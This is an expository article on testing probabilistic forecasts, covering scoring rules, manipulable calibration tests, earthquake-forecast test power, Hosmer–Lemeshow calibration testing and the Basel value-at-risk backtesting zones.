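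| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.2 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Fails the test of the mean | 98% | almost never |
| Fails the test of spread | 9% | almost always |
| Expected log-score loss per observation | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The flat incident forecast from the first section has the same weakness. It passed on a single count of 70, but it gives only a 1 in 100 chance of fewer than 100 incidents in each of two consecutive months. A tester who looked at several months together would soon reject it.

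A test of spread can detect B's vagueness because B overstates the uncertainty. But a forecast can also be vague because the forecaster knows little. Suppose the true mean changes from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2.83 around 0, and each day's outcome has a standard deviation of 1 around that day's mean. Over many days the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, exactly as B forecasts, so B passes tests of both the mean and the spread as often as a perfect forecast would. Another forecaster knows each day's mean but always states it 0.2 too high. After 400 days, this forecaster would fail a test of the average forecast error 98 percent of the time.

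B's expected loss is now 1.10 a day, compared with 0.02 for the forecaster who fails. B is like a weather forecaster who always issues the historical average. Checking B's mean and spread more carefully won't help, because both are correct. A comparison test would usually identify the better forecaster in fewer than ten days. Brehmer and colleagues also distinguish absolute from relative performance. They accept that goodness-of-fit checks are important when building a model, but consider them poorly suited to choosing among finished ones. They also cite an earlier warning that focusing on absolute performance may give modellers the wrong incentives.

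### A test statistic that rewards vagueness

CSEP's likelihood test passes B, even though it uses the whole forecast and not just its mean. For a normal forecast, the likelihood is low when the observations are far from the forecast mean relative to the forecast standard deviation. The test therefore checks spread, but it rejects a forecast only when the observations are too spread out. Under B they are much too close together, so their likelihood is unusually high. In the original example with 400 observations, A fails this test about 14 percent of the time.

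Heinrich and colleagues proved a more general result about the test statistic γ, which they call the quantile score. This γ is unrelated to the error in the mean above. If outcome y occurs, γ is the probability the forecast gave to outcomes no more likely than y. As before, only a low γ counts against a forecast.

In the theorem, a forecast P₁ is more uniform than P₂ if, for every k, the k largest probabilities of P₁ add up to no more than the k largest of P₂, and to strictly less for at least one k. The theorem also assumes that P₁, P₂ and the true distribution Q have the same *probability ranks*, meaning that they rank the outcomes in the same order of likelihood. Under these conditions, the expected γ of P₁ is at least as high as that of P₂, even if P₂ is closer to Q. If P₁ is more uniform than Q, its expected γ is strictly higher than that of a perfect forecast. The quantile score is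 therefore not proper.

The proof is short. Number the outcomes from most to least likely, which is the same order for all three distributions. Ignoring ties, if outcome k occurs, a forecast with probabilities p₁, p₂, … gets

γ = 1 − (p₁ + … + p_{k−1}).

Averaging over the true probabilities q₁, q₂, … gives

E[γ] = 1 − Σₖ qₖ (p₁ + … + p_{k−1}).

A more uniform forecast has an equal or smaller sum in the brackets for every k, so its expected γ is equal or higher. The true probabilities appear only as weights, and having each p close to the corresponding q does not in itself raise the expected γ.

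Suppose an AI service has no incidents on 70 percent of days, one on 26 percent, and several on 4 percent.

| Forecast (none, one, several) | Expected γ | Chance of failing on one day | Expected log-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 22%, 3% | 0.766 | 4% | 0.007 |
| 70%, 26%, 4% (true) | 0.780 | 4% | 0 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.834 | 0% | 0.087 |
| 35%, 33%, 32% | 0.882 | 0% | 0.340 |

Expected γ rises from the top of the table to the bottom, so the forecast with the largest loss gets the best score.

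Equal probability ranks are a strong assumption, because both forecasts must order the possible outcomes from most to least likely in the same way. Poisson forecasts of 50 and 60 violate it, since 50 incidents are more likely than 60 under the first and less likely under the second. Two earthquake maps that put the danger in different places also violate it. The theorem does not imply that a vague forecast always passes, and the uniform forecast failed the S-test every year.

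Heinrich and colleagues used simulations to see whether the bias persists without equal ranks. They divided a region into 100 bins and created four forecasts, each giving a Poisson rate for every bin. The most uniform forecast had a rate of 0.6 in every bin. In the others, the rate rose linearly from the first bin to the last, going from 0.15 to 0.75 in the least uniform. They treated each forecast in turn as the truth and tested all four against it, repeating each of the 16 combinations 1,000 times. Whichever forecast was true, the more uniform ones had a higher average γ and failed less often.

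The four forecasts also differed in their expected totals, which were 60, 55, 50 and 45 events. Forecasts of too few events tend to fail the likelihood test anyway, so this simulation does not isolate the effect of a vague map. A second simulation isolated that effect by using four maps with the same expected total and giving every artificial catalogue the same number of events as the observed one. The density of events rose from left to right on each map, slightly on the most uniform (0.9 to 1.1) and steeply on the least uniform (0.6 to 1.4). The more uniform maps again failed less often.

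A normal approximation for 100 events gives an estimate of the bias. The steep forecast fails about 56 percent of the time when the true slope is slight, while the slight forecast fails less than 0.1 percent of the time when the true slope is steep. The expected log-score loss is almost the same in both cases, about 1.5 to 1.6 over the 100 events.

The formula for the likelihood also helps explain why the uniform forecast passed the L-test every year in the global experiment. When every cell has nearly the same rate, the likelihood depends very little on where earthquakes happen. With about 100 earthquakes expected in 64,800 cells, each extra earthquake lowers the log-likelihood by about 6.5, and chance variation in the total moves it by about 65. If two earthquakes fall in the same cell, it drops by only another 0.7. For the uniform forecast, the L-test in effect tested for too many earthquakes.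 The S-test removes the variation in the total, which is probably why it could detect the clustering that the L-test missed.

### What two-sided tests leave unsolved

Heinrich and colleagues propose rejecting a forecast when γ is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. At the 5 percent level, a forecast would fail if γ were below 0.025 or above 0.975. With this change, the true distribution had the lowest chance of failing in every case in both simulations. In the example with the two slopes, the forecast that is too steep fails about 44 percent of the time, and the one that is too slight fails about 41 percent of the time. High values of γ occur in real earthquake experiments, so the change would affect which forecasts pass.

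A two-sided test still rejects forecasts with small errors when there is enough data. Forecast A, with a loss of 0.02, would fail the two-sided likelihood test about 80 percent of the time at 10,000 observations.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the true distribution is again normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecast has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. The wrong mean makes the observations less likely than they should be, and the excess spread makes them more likely by the same amount on average. With 400 observations, this forecast fails the two-sided likelihood test about 2 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a perfect forecast. Yet its expected loss is 0.35 per observation, and a simple test of the mean would reject it immediately. The two-sided test therefore doesn't always give the true distribution the lowest failure rate, although it did in the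 simulations.

Under a uniform map, every possible catalogue has the same likelihood if the number of events is fixed and no two share a cell. The test statistic then contains no information about where the events occurred, and making the test two-sided does not change that.

The theorem appeared in a research note from the Norwegian Computing Center. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2021) developed the note's other ideas but left the theorem out. The omission is little reason to doubt the theorem, because the proof is simple enough to check. The later paper concentrates on using proper scores to compare forecasts. It recommends the log score whenever all the competing forecasts allow it, partly because tests based on that score tend to have more power.

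### Forecasters who know the test

The vague forecasts discussed so far were honest, but a forecaster who knows the test in advance can also design forecasts to pass it, perhaps without knowing anything about the subject.

Calibration is the best-known example. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and the tester checks only calibration. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that the forecaster can pass in the long run, whatever the weather, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Olszewski and Sandroni describe this result and later research in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009).

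One method corrects the forecaster's record using only past forecasts and whether it rained after them. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0, 10 and 20 percent. If the record for one of these numbers is about right, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 30 and 40 percent, where it rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster picks between them at random. A dry day improves the record for 30 percent, and a wet day improves the record for 40 percent. With the right odds, the errors shrink over time to about the gap between the round numbers.

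Olszewski and Sandroni study a general version of the problem. An expert, Bob, announces a theory that gives a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. A tester, Alice, announces in advance which sequences would lead her to reject each theory. She wants a test that rarely rejects the true theory. Her test is *manipulable* if Bob can randomize his choice of theory so that he will probably pass whatever sequence occurs.

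Many standard tests are manipulable, including every test that rarely rejects the truth and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob's theory made along the way. Olszewski and Sandroni prove the same for any test in which every pass comes after a finite number of observations. This includes any test that must end in a pass or a fail by a fixed date. They treat the test as a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew how nature generated the data, he could announce that process and would probably pass. A minimax theorem then guarantees him a random strategy that does almost as well without that knowledge.

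The *global category test* is one that Bob cannot manipulate. Alice starts with an infinite list of sequences chosen so that any finite run of outcomes is the beginning of at least one of them. Around each listed sequence she marks a set of similar ones, small enough that Bob's theory gives all the marked sets together a probability of at most 1/2. She repeats this with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Bob fails if the data fall inside the marked sets at every stage and are not on the list. A true theory has zero probability of failing, but for any random strategy Bob uses, there are sequences on which he is certain to fail.

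For this protection, Alice needs Bob's entire theory, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. The original test also needs infinite data. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many observations, with a small chance of rejecting the true theory, but it cannot give every successful theory a final pass in finite time.

The guarantee is also weak, because it ensures that Bob could fail but not that he is likely to. For any finite list of ways nature might behave, Bob can make failure as improbable as he likes under all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and write that they are "not confidently advocating" the test. They show that the test would deter an ignorant expert who faces a large enough penalty for failing, but only if that expert judges each strategy by its worst possible outcome.

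Easier solutions may exist under other conditions. Olszewski and Sandroni cite one test that can be manipulated in principle, but only with a great deal of computation, and another that works if Alice restricts the theories Bob may announce. Keeping the test secret could also help, since no single strategy passes all the standard tests. Choosing among them at random is less effective, because if Bob knows the odds Alice uses, he can still find a strategy that will probably pass.

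## Simulations in which the truth is known

Nobody knows the true earthquake rate in each cell, so testing TripleS against real earthquakes could not show whether it should have failed. In a simulation, the investigator chooses the true rates and a computer generates data from them. Testing the true forecast on many artificial datasets gives the rate of false rejection, and testing a wrong forecast on them gives the power. Seismologists who did this found that an earthquake test passed a worthless map when data were sparse. Medical statisticians found that, with plentiful data, a medical test failed models that were almost exactly right.

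### A worthless map that passes

CSEP's S-test checks only locations. It rejected the uniform forecast every year in the global experiment, which had about 100 earthquakes a year and used cells one degree wide. CSEP's standard cells are a tenth as wide, so it takes 6.48 million of them to cover the globe. Asim, Hainzl and colleagues (2023) calculated how well the S-test works on grids this fine in *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests*.

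Calculating the test's power requires a true model of earthquakes, and Khawaja, Hainzl and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that none is available. In *Effects of Spatial Grid Resolution on the Statistical Power of Testing Earthquake Forecast Models*, an earlier presentation of the same work by the same lead author, they used GEAR1 as a stand-in. GEAR1 is a global model that combines past earthquakes with measurements of how the Earth's crust is deforming. They then calculated how often the S-test would reject a uniform forecast if earthquakes followed GEAR1.

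The S-test's power fell as the number of cells rose. On a grid of 4.2 million cells, it rejected the uniform forecast only with more than 32,000 earthquakes. It takes about 300 years for that many earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more to occur worldwide.

A test of a uniform forecast loses power when almost every earthquake has a cell to itself, because on a grid of equal cells only earthquakes that share a cell count as evidence against the forecast. Suppose all the earthquakes in a region occur at random places within 1 percent of its area. On a grid of 10,000 cells, 20 earthquakes fall among 100 active cells, and at least two share a cell about 87 percent of the time. Under the uniform forecast this would happen less than 2 percent of the time, so a single shared cell is enough to fail the forecast. On a grid of a million cells, the same 20 earthquakes fall among 10,000 active cells, and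 the power drops from about 87 percent to about 2 percent. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 18 earthquakes on the coarse grid and 180 on the fine one.

The global figure of 32,000 is much higher, possibly because cells on a world map differ in area. A forecast with the same rate per square kilometre everywhere assigns more earthquakes to the larger cells near the equator. Many real earthquakes happen at low latitudes, which raises the forecast's likelihood and could hide the effect of shared cells.

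### Cells of varying size

The researchers' remedy is to use small cells only where there are enough data to fill them. Khawaja, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Resolution Grids in Earthquake Forecasting*, build such grids with a method called Quadtree, which divides a square map of the world into four squares, then each of those into four, and so on. Eleven rounds give about 4.2 million cells. In a data-based grid, the division stops early wherever past earthquakes are scarce. To move a forecast to the new grid, the tester adds up the forecast's expected earthquake counts within each larger cell.

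Asim and colleagues found that, on grids of this kind, the S-test reached its maximum power with as few as eight earthquakes. The minimum had been four in the conference abstract and 16 in the slides, so the exact figure is uncertain, but all three are far smaller than 32,000.

Khawaja and colleagues justify the change partly by noting that 28,465 earthquakes over 37 years fell in less than 1 percent of the global cells. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the earthquakes could have filled only 0.44 percent of the cells even if no two had shared one. The figures for California are better evidence. In that region, 25,227 smaller earthquakes left 70 percent of the 7,682 cells empty, while an even scatter would have left about 4 percent empty.

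The S-test cannot detect a forecast that puts earthquakes in the wrong part of a cell, so larger cells allow larger location errors to go unnoticed. A uniform map is also about the easiest wrong map to reject. Eight earthquakes would probably not be enough to reject a map that was only slightly worse than GEAR1.

### How many cells need earthquakes

A companion study, *Towards improving the spatial testability of aftershock forecast models* (Khawaja, Maleki Asayesh and colleagues, 2023), offers a guideline for how much data is enough when using two scores to compare forecasts. Both scores turn a forecast into alarms, one in every cell whose forecast rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

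The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the share of earthquake cells that had an alarm against the share of empty cells that had one, for every threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0.5 for random guessing. When nearly all cells are empty, even a large number of false alarms barely changes the second share. The other score, MCC-F1, is less vulnerable to this problem. It combines the F1 score, which balances missed earthquakes against false alarms, with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

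MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of cells correctly and wrongly left without one.

The simulations used a "Coulomb" model as the truth. This model calculates where a large earthquake has raised or lowered the stress in the surrounding rock, and forecasts aftershocks only where the stress rose. The rival forecast used only distance from the fault. The researchers generated up to 500 aftershocks from the Coulomb model and then placed a few in areas where the stress had fallen. With only three aftershocks in those areas, the two models' ROC scores began to overlap across 100 simulated catalogues, so the cruder forecast could score higher. The Coulomb model had forecast a rate of zero there, much as TripleS had in some of its cells. When the grid had the same number of cells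 but smaller ones near the fault, the scores stayed separate with up to seven such aftershocks.

For the guideline, the researchers used a square grid of 1,600 cells and added aftershocks until a chosen number of cells had at least one. They counted the forecasts as distinguishable if the Coulomb model's 1st-percentile score was above its rival's 99th. If every aftershock followed the Coulomb model, 3 percent of cells needed to contain aftershocks for the forecasts to be distinguishable. With strays in ten cells, the minimum rose to about 5 percent for MCC-F1 and 8 percent for ROC. The researchers recommend the last two figures as minimums, but both come from one pair of forecasts and one number of strays. More strays or a stronger rival would probably raise them.

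### A nearly perfect model that fails

Hospitals face the opposite problem when they test models that predict deaths. Many of these models use logistic regression, a formula that turns facts such as a patient's age and diagnosis into a probability. The *Hosmer–Lemeshow test* checks the calibration of those probabilities. The tester sorts patients by predicted risk into g groups, usually ten, and computes

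H = Σₖ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / [Eₖ(1 − Eₖ/nₖ)],

where group k has nₖ patients, Eₖ expected deaths and Oₖ observed deaths. For a correct model tested on the data used to fit it, H has approximately a chi-square distribution with g − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten groups, the model fails at the 5 percent level if H is above 15.5.

In *Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care*, Kramer and Zimmerman (2007) simulated intensive-care patients with 23 risk variables, creating 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes. When the predictions were exactly right, the number of patients did not affect the test's results. The researchers then made observed mortality differ from predicted mortality by 0.4 percent.

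| Patients | Tests that failed the model | Approximate rate expected for a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 10% (starting point) |
| 10,000 | 34% | 17% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 74% |

The last column starts from the 10 percent result and assumes that the error within each risk group did not change as the number of patients grew. The actual failures rose faster than this column shows, so the errors within groups may have varied between sizes. Even the slower rise in the column would make the result depend heavily on how many patients a hospital had.

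Data from real patients show the same pattern. *External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients required substantial sample sizes* (2007) tested mortality models on 41,239 Dutch intensive-care admissions and on random subsamples. It found calibration tests "extremely sensitive to sample size". According to a later review, *Evaluation of simplified acute physiology score 3 performance*, all the models failed on the full database but did better in the subsamples.

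In *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, Connelly and Lalonde describe a similar case from retailing. One of them had tried several sensible models at work on more than a million records, and none passed. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 customers each from a dataset of 1.1 million. A model of repeat purchases failed in 6 percent of the samples, close to the 5 percent expected of a perfect model.

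### Attempts to correct the test

Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, describes a correction that he published with Paul and Pennell in 2013. Their simulations showed that the test's power rises with the number of patients and falls with the number of groups. They therefore proposed using more groups in larger samples. For n patients, of whom m died, the rule for samples between 1,000 and 25,000 is

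g = max{10, min[m/2, (n − m)/2, 2 + 8(n/1000)²]}.

The researchers chose the last term because it kept power in their simulations close to its level with 1,000 patients and ten groups. The term contains a square because a fixed error raises H in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of H for a correct model is about √(2(g − 2)). To keep the ratio of the two constant, g − 2 must grow in proportion to n².

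The rule gives 34 groups for 2,000 patients and 130 for 4,000. At 25,000 it would give 5,002. Beyond that size there are usually too few deaths for so many groups, so the limit of m/2 applies and the test becomes too powerful again. Yu, Xu and Zhu (2017), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets*, found that the rule also performs poorly for some models at smaller sample sizes.

Using many small groups can prevent the test from detecting that a model is wrong. *A modified Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links* (2026) simulated 16,000 records in groups of ten, close to the group size that the 2013 rule would give. The model assumed the wrong shape for the relation between risk factors and outcomes. The standard test detected this 0 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a modified version.

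Other corrections test smaller samples. For datasets of at least 100,000 records, Lemeshow and three colleagues recommend drawing 100 subsets of 5,000 and failing the model if it fails on more than 10 of them. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a procedure that uses resampling to estimate how often the model would fail at a standard size, such as 500 or 1,000, and then rejects the model with that probability. At a standard size of 5,000, the test again fails models for errors too small to matter to patients, so the choice of size implicitly sets how much error is tolerated.

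Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, divide out the effect of sample size to measure how badly a model fits, with a confidence interval. They then test whether the fit is acceptable for practical purposes, even if it is imperfect. Someone must still decide how much misfit to tolerate, but that decision is explicit and stays the same as data accumulate.

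Without a stated tolerance, anyone whose model fails the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can attribute the failure to the test's known sensitivity to sample size. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* describes a model that passed the test on the data used to build it but failed on the validation data, with a p-value of 0.002. The developers noted that the test is highly sensitive to sample size and judged the model adequately calibrated. They may be right, since they also cited a calibration curve and an analysis of clinical benefit.

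A model can pass even when the sample is large. Lemeshow tested an intensive-care model on the 37,913 patients used to develop it, using 28 different numbers of groups from 10 to 1,000. The model passed every time, and the lowest p-value was 0.058. When tested on 4,212 other patients with 15 different numbers of groups, it failed once.

### Reading a result alongside its power

The S-test and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can have very different power even when both are run at the 5 percent level. Passing the S-test on the finest global grid is almost no evidence for a map if a uniform map would also have passed. If a model with a 0.4 percent error would fail the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with 50,000 patients, then a mortality model's failure at that sample size is weak evidence that it is unsafe to use.

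Before collecting any data, a tester can simulate one candidate with an error too small to matter and another with an error too large to accept, then check whether the test tells them apart. If both usually pass, the test needs more data or a better design. If both usually fail, the tester should replace the null hypothesis of a perfect fit with one that allows a tolerance.

### What simulation cannot show about real candidates

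The accuracy of these calculations depends on the assumed truth. If Asim and colleagues drew their artificial earthquakes independently, as CSEP's Poisson tests do, their catalogues had fewer tight clusters than real ones. Real aftershocks often share a cell, so the S-test may reject a uniform map sooner than in the simulations. Power also depends on the kind of error the investigator simulated, and real candidates may be wrong in other ways.

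A simulation also cannot establish which real candidate is better. The Coulomb model was the better forecast in the aftershock simulations because the researchers had generated the aftershocks from it. Khawaja and colleagues then tested both forecasts on real aftershocks of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan and the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. The distance rule had the larger area under the ROC curve on all four grids for both earthquakes. For Chi-Chi, it scored 0.71 to 0.79, while the Coulomb model scored 0.39 to 0.45, worse than random guessing. Many of the aftershocks occurred where, according to the Coulomb model, stress had fallen.

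The researchers also tried a version of the Coulomb model with more realistic assumptions about fault direction. It did better but still scored lower than the distance rule on every ROC comparison. On MCC-F1, it scored higher than the distance rule in five of the six comparisons on grids with equal-sized cells and lower in both comparisons on grids with cells of varying size. They concluded that the basic Coulomb model needs further adjustment before anyone uses it to forecast aftershocks.

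## How bank and drug regulators set pass-fail rules

Bank and drug regulators have used statistical tests as pass-fail rules for decades. Bank supervisors test banks' own forecasts of trading losses, and a bank whose forecasts fail must hold more capital. Drug regulators test whether a copy of a medicine delivers the same amount of drug as the original, and a copy that fails cannot go on sale. Both found that a single test for "no discrepancy" worked poorly as a rule. Bank supervisors replaced the single threshold with three zones. Drug regulators set a tolerance and required manufacturers to prove that their copies fell within it.

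### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is money from their owners that can absorb losses. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is a forecast of how large those losses could be. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99 percent level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*, and the share of days that are not exceptions is the model's *coverage*.

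The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes rules that national authorities then adopt. In the 1990s it let banks calculate their capital from their own VaR models, which gave them a reason to report low numbers. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore introduced a *backtest*, which compares past forecasts with what happened. Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions over the last 12 months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If exceptions are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

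P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

The Committee used this formula to work out how often each possible threshold would lead to an error. These are some of the main entries:

| A model fails if it has | Accurate model (99% coverage) fails | 98% coverage passes | 97% coverage passes | 95% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more exceptions | 91.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
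| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A threshold of five would fail about one accurate model in nine. A threshold of ten would almost never fail an accurate model, but it would pass most models with 97 percent coverage. Such a model has three times as many exceptions as one with 99 percent coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, its VaR is about 19 percent too low, at 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33.

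The Committee concluded that no single threshold kept both errors low, and rejected using one. With 1,000 days of data, a threshold of 18 exceptions would keep both errors below 2 percent for models with 99 and 97 percent coverage. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and a bank could hold too little capital for most of that time before anyone noticed.

### Three zones instead of one threshold

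The Basel Committee divided the possible results into green, yellow and red zones. It kept the same boundaries in its current rules, in *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, but renamed the middle zone amber.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now | Chance for an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% |
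| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The multiplier scales the bank's own risk estimate up to a capital requirement. In 1996 it applied to VaR, and it now applies to *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions. The surcharges are proportionally nearly the same as before, rising from 13 percent at five exceptions to 33 percent at ten.

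The Committee chose the surcharges to roughly correct the error implied by each number of exceptions. For example, five exceptions in 250 days imply 98 percent coverage. Under a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1 percent of days is about 13 or 14 percent larger than the loss it exceeds on 2 percent, so the bank needs that much more capital. The Committee also allowed for "fat tails", where very large losses are more common than under a normal distribution.

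The zone boundaries allow more false rejections than they appear to. The amber zone begins at five exceptions, the first count where an accurate model has at least a 95 percent chance of producing that many or fewer. But an accurate model produces five or more in 10.8 percent of years. A conventional 5 percent test would start at six, a count that an accurate model reaches or exceeds in 4.1 percent of years.

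Graded surcharges reduce the harm from such errors. The table below shows the average result for banks with different coverage, calculated from the Committee's probabilities and the current multipliers, assuming that losses are normally distributed and capital is proportional to VaR. It excludes anything supervisors do beyond the surcharge.

| True coverage | VaR compared with an accurate model | Average surcharge | Capital compared with an accurate model |
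|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 133% | 0% | 131% |
| 99% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| 98% | 88% | 11% | 96% |
| 97% | 81% | 21% | 96% |
| 95% | 71% | 32% | 91% |

A bank that understates its VaR by 19 percent reduces its capital by only about 4 percent on average, because surcharges offset most of the reduction. A bank with an accurate model incurs a surcharge in about one year in nine, but averaged over all years this adds under 2 percent to its capital. No pass-fail threshold on 250 days of data could separate these two banks at so low a cost. Under the zones, the surcharge still jumps from zero to 13 percent at the fifth exception.

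### What happens in each zone

A green result normally has no consequences. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors were to presume that a result in the middle zone called for a surcharge unless the bank could show that its model was "fundamentally sound". The Committee said it did not want to punish banks for bad luck alone, so it asked them to document and explain every exception.

It listed several possible explanations. The most serious is that the bank's systems recorded its positions incorrectly. The model may also be too coarse for some products, the market may have moved more than anyone could reasonably have expected, or traders may have lost money on positions they opened and closed within the day. Supervisors could also look at the size of each excess loss and at separate backtests for different parts of the bank. The amber zone is a prompt to find out what went wrong, which is also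 how seismologists came to use consistency tests.

In the red zone, the supervisor was to raise the multiplier automatically. The only exemption was for a sudden change in how markets behave, which could cause many exceptions in a few days. Because those exceptions would share a single cause, counting them as independent would be the same mistake as counting three aftershocks in one cell as three separate events. The Committee wanted supervisors to use this exemption only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

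The current rules leave less room for judgement in the amber zone. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* states that the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement there. In the red zone, the supervisor must either raise the multiplier or forbid the bank to use its model. If a bank cannot calculate its VaR or its profit for a day, that day counts as an exception.

Individual trading desks face a separate limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level must stop using its own model and switch to the regulator's standard formula. An accurate model would fail this test about twice in a million years, while one with only 95 percent coverage would pass 52 percent of the time. Here the Committee tolerates many false acceptances to avoid a false rejection, perhaps because losing the model is a much heavier penalty than a surcharge.

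Desks must also show that their risk model captures what drives their profits. The test compares the daily profits calculated by the risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems. A desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. Because these limits apply to the size of the discrepancy, they directly set how much error the Committee tolerates. A desk with an amber result, between the two zones, may keep its model, but a desk that has lost its model needs a green result to get it back.

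### Passing by overstating the risk

A bank can pass the backtest easily by overstating its risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) studied the six largest Canadian commercial banks over a total of 7,354 trading days. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The paper estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19 and 79 percent.

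*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?* (Wang and Deng, 2006) is an earlier student project by two of the same researchers. They could not get the data from the banks or the regulator, so they wrote software to read daily figures off the graphs in annual reports. Four of the six banks had no exceptions. Bank of Montreal and Royal Bank of Canada could have cut their VaR by more than 80 percent without failing a test for too many exceptions. Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days. An accurate VaR would have been so low that losses exceeded it on nearly half of those 28 days.

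The profit figures may explain part of the gap. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees, commissions and income from trades made during the day. VaR measures only the risk of the positions a bank held at the end of the previous day, so steady fee income can hide losses that the model failed to predict. Regulators had warned of this in the 1996 framework, and the current rules exclude fees and commissions.

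Making the backtest two-sided would do little to detect overstatement within a year. An accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1 percent of years, so even a count of zero is not significant at the 5 percent level. Over Bank of Montreal's 1,268 days, the chance of an accurate model having no exceptions would be about three in a million.

Regulators have deliberately accepted that the backtest lets banks overstate their value at risk (VaR). Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, point out that a supervisor does not mind if a bank holds more capital than it needs. The capital rule also discourages overstatement, because a bank that overstates its VaR by a third needs about a third more capital. Pérignon and colleagues thought the Canadian banks overstated their VaR because they were extremely cautious and underestimated how much gains in one business offset losses in another.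 The researchers also considered the cost to society of inflated estimates.

A record with few exceptions does not prove safety in a crisis. Campbell reported in *The risk of value-at-risk* that exceptions soared at the world's leading banks in 2008, when markets became much more volatile. A model that adjusts slowly can overstate the risk in quiet years and understate it when conditions change.

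### Comparing a bank's model with a standard one

A comparison test can penalise overstatement as well as understatement. It needs a score that is best, on average, when a bank reports its true VaR. Risk measures for which such a score exists are called *elicitable*, and VaR is one of them. For a 99 percent VaR, one such score charges the bank each day

0.01 × VaR + max(loss − VaR, 0),

where a lower total is better. Raising the VaR by $1 costs one cent every day and saves $1 on each day with an exception. This is worthwhile only while exceptions happen on more than 1 percent of days, so the best choice is the true VaR. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the true VaR is $10 million. A bank that reports $10 million pays an average of about $115,000 a day. One that reports $20 million pays $200,000, and one that reports $5 million pays $310,000.

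Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, which led to a debate over whether anyone could backtest it properly. Later work showed that a suitable score exists for expected shortfall and VaR together. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) used this result to propose *comparative backtests*. The tester scores the bank's model and a standard model on the same days, then applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the average difference in scores.

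They compared this with the traditional method in a simulation. Each day's return was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that changed daily. An informed model used each day's mean, while a simplistic model used only the long-run distribution of returns, which had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. They generated 250 days of returns and repeated the experiment 10,000 times.

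Both models produce exceptions on exactly 1 percent of days in the long run. The informed model landed in the green zone of the traditional VaR backtest 89.35 percent of the time, and the Committee's formula gives the simplistic model almost the same chance, 89.2 percent. The models differ in when their exceptions occur. The simplistic model always reports a VaR of 3.29, which losses exceed about once in 2,000 days when the day's mean is 0, but about one day in ten when the mean is −2. A supervisor who only counts exceptions cannot see that the simplistic model's are concentrated on the worst days.

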